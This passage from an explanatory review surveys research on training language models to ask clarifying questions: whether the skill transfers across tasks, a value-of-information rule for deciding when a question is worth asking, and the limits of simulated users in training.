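An open-ended request like the buyer's rarely comes with any of these. The first two methods are probably easiest for a company that already has records of past requests and their outcomes.

### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

If asking good questions is a general skill, a model could learn it from simple games and use it with patients or customers. Kriz and colleagues reported that training on Twenty Questions improved a model's medical questioning, but Li and colleagues found that training on two of their three puzzles did not help with the third.

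The medical result comes from MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient. Kriz and colleagues tested a separate model from the one they had trained on animals. They trained this one on Twenty Questions games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, and took the disease names from MediQ's answer options. The model asked each patient five questions, and GPT-5 then chose a diagnosis.

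On 95 dermatology cases whose correct diagnosis wasn't in the training games, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. On 92 cases from specialties outside the training, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. These gains amount to nine more correct diagnoses in 187 cases. The average probability that GPT-5 assigned to the correct diagnosis also rose, by 3.2 points in dermatology and 5.3 in the other specialties. The improvement may well be real, but the training games and the test conversations were both about diseases, so it doesn't show transfer to other subjects.

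In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained Llama on two puzzles and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. The puzzles shared a format so that unfamiliar formatting couldn't explain a failure. After training on films and words, the model still solved no circuits. The tests it ran on the circuits gathered enough information to identify them in only 4.7% of games, down from 45.7% before training, partly because it often repeated tests.

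The researchers also asked the model to pick the most informative of eight candidate questions in an unfamiliar puzzle, to see whether it could at least recognize a good one. Training on two puzzles fell short of the standard they had set in advance in all three combinations. On circuits, the model seemed to have learned to favor inputs with many ones, which made its first test less informative than the untrained model's.

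The studies' results could conflict because of their tasks or their training methods. Questions about a rash are much the same in a guessing game and in a consultation, but a circuit test and a comparison of two films have almost nothing in common. AR-BED rewards any reasoning that leads to a good question, while copying teaches the model one way of recording its beliefs for each puzzle. Neither team tried its method on the other's tasks, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

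In one study GPT-5 made the final diagnosis, while in the other Llama had to solve the puzzles itself. This difference matters less because Li and colleagues scored the questions separately from the solutions, and training on other puzzles hardly improved the questions.

Hartmann and colleagues came closer to testing whether an everyday guessing game can teach medical questioning. They trained models on 20 categories such as fruit, cities and sports, then tested them on MediQ without any medical training. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 54.1% to 54.2%, and it became slightly more likely to commit to a wrong answer.

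The customer service clarifier, trained only on retail tasks, also raised the Qwen3-8B agent's success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 17.3%, a gain of one or two tasks out of 50. So far, the evidence supports transfer to new subjects within a familiar kind of conversation, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a general ability to find the decisive question.

### When a question isn't worth asking

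Even a good question takes up the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply Howard's value of information to the choice between asking and acting. Under their rule, which needs no training, the model asks only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden the question puts on the user.

In one of their experiments, a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10 points and a correct guess in an animal guessing game is worth 1. If a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, it adds 1 point to the expected score in the medical case and 0.1 in the game. If asking deducts 0.2 points, the model should question the patient but guess the animal without asking. A rule of asking until the model is 90% confident would treat both cases alike.

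The table shows the method's scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the two tasks. Each score is the value of the model's answers minus a penalty for its questions. The comparison methods include asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reaches a set level of confidence.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
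| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule won at the three lower costs and lost at the two higher ones. The wins are impressive because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and chose the best rival for each cost in hindsight. At a cost of 0.20, asking nothing would have worked better than following the rule.

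A model with accurate beliefs couldn't score worse on average than it would by never asking, because it would ask only when it expected a question to improve its score. Gemini must therefore have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses, which carry most of the points, than for animals. The rule is thus least reliable when questions are burdensome, which is when a user would most want it to work.

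With this rule, nobody has to choose a confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide how much a correct answer matters compared with the burden of asking a question. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a user will probably resent the tenth more than the first. They also had the model choose from a prepared set of questions, so the experiments don't test whether it could write good ones.

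The training methods account more crudely for the burden of asking questions. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 points for an unnecessary question, regardless of how much the answer is worth to the user. ASIG deducts 1 point for every question and also ignores the stakes. AR-BED's reward includes no penalty for asking. A developer could multiply the reward for a correct answer by that answer's value to the user and subtract a realistic penalty for each question.

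Asking too many questions can hurt an agent's performance even when asking carries no penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports that an agent's success rate in customer-service tasks rose from about 15% to over 21% as the limit on questions increased, then leveled off or fell at higher limits. The paper suggests that the extra conversation distracted the agent.

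### Users who always know what they meant

In all of these experiments, a program or another language model played the user. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* receives the ambiguous question and a statement of what the user "actually meant". It is told to reply in under 20 words, give only the detail the model asked for, never state a figure from the table, and object to vague questions.

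These rules stop vague questions from earning a high reward, and the customer-service clarifier trained with a similarly strict simulated user for the same reason. But such a user always knows the answer, tells the truth and never loses patience. A real buyer might not know which shipment a customer is asking about, or might say "the usual one".

One experiment shows how much the simulated user's reliability matters. The researchers replaced GPT-4o as CIGAsk's simulated user with two smaller Qwen models and checked eight conversations by hand. The 7-billion-parameter model replied with the intended meaning in all eight, and CIGAsk's results barely changed. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in only one. For example, it said research and development when the intended meaning was selling and administrative expenses.

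With the unreliable user, CIGAsk asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Asking less is a sensible response to bad replies. By the same logic, a model trained only with perfect users will probably ask real people too often and rely too heavily on their replies.

Another weakness of AR-BED is that the model could learn to ask questions that suit GPT-5 in particular, because GPT-5 fills almost every other role. It generates the training games, judges how likely each reply is, and, in the medical test, plays the patient and makes the diagnosis. The simulated patient also repeats facts from a medical record word for word, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

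In Li and colleagues' word puzzle, the trained model wrongly ruled out the correct word in about 2% of games. It usually then repeated the same guess until the game ended. The program it had learned from never made this mistake, so none of its training games showed how to recover. A wrong reply from a real user could leave a model in much the same position, with the right answer already ruled out.

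Developers could train models with simulated users who sometimes say "I don't know", contradict themselves or correct an earlier reply. The training would then reward a model for noticing that replies conflict and asking again. How often simulated users should do this depends on how often real users do, which developers can learn only from real conversations.
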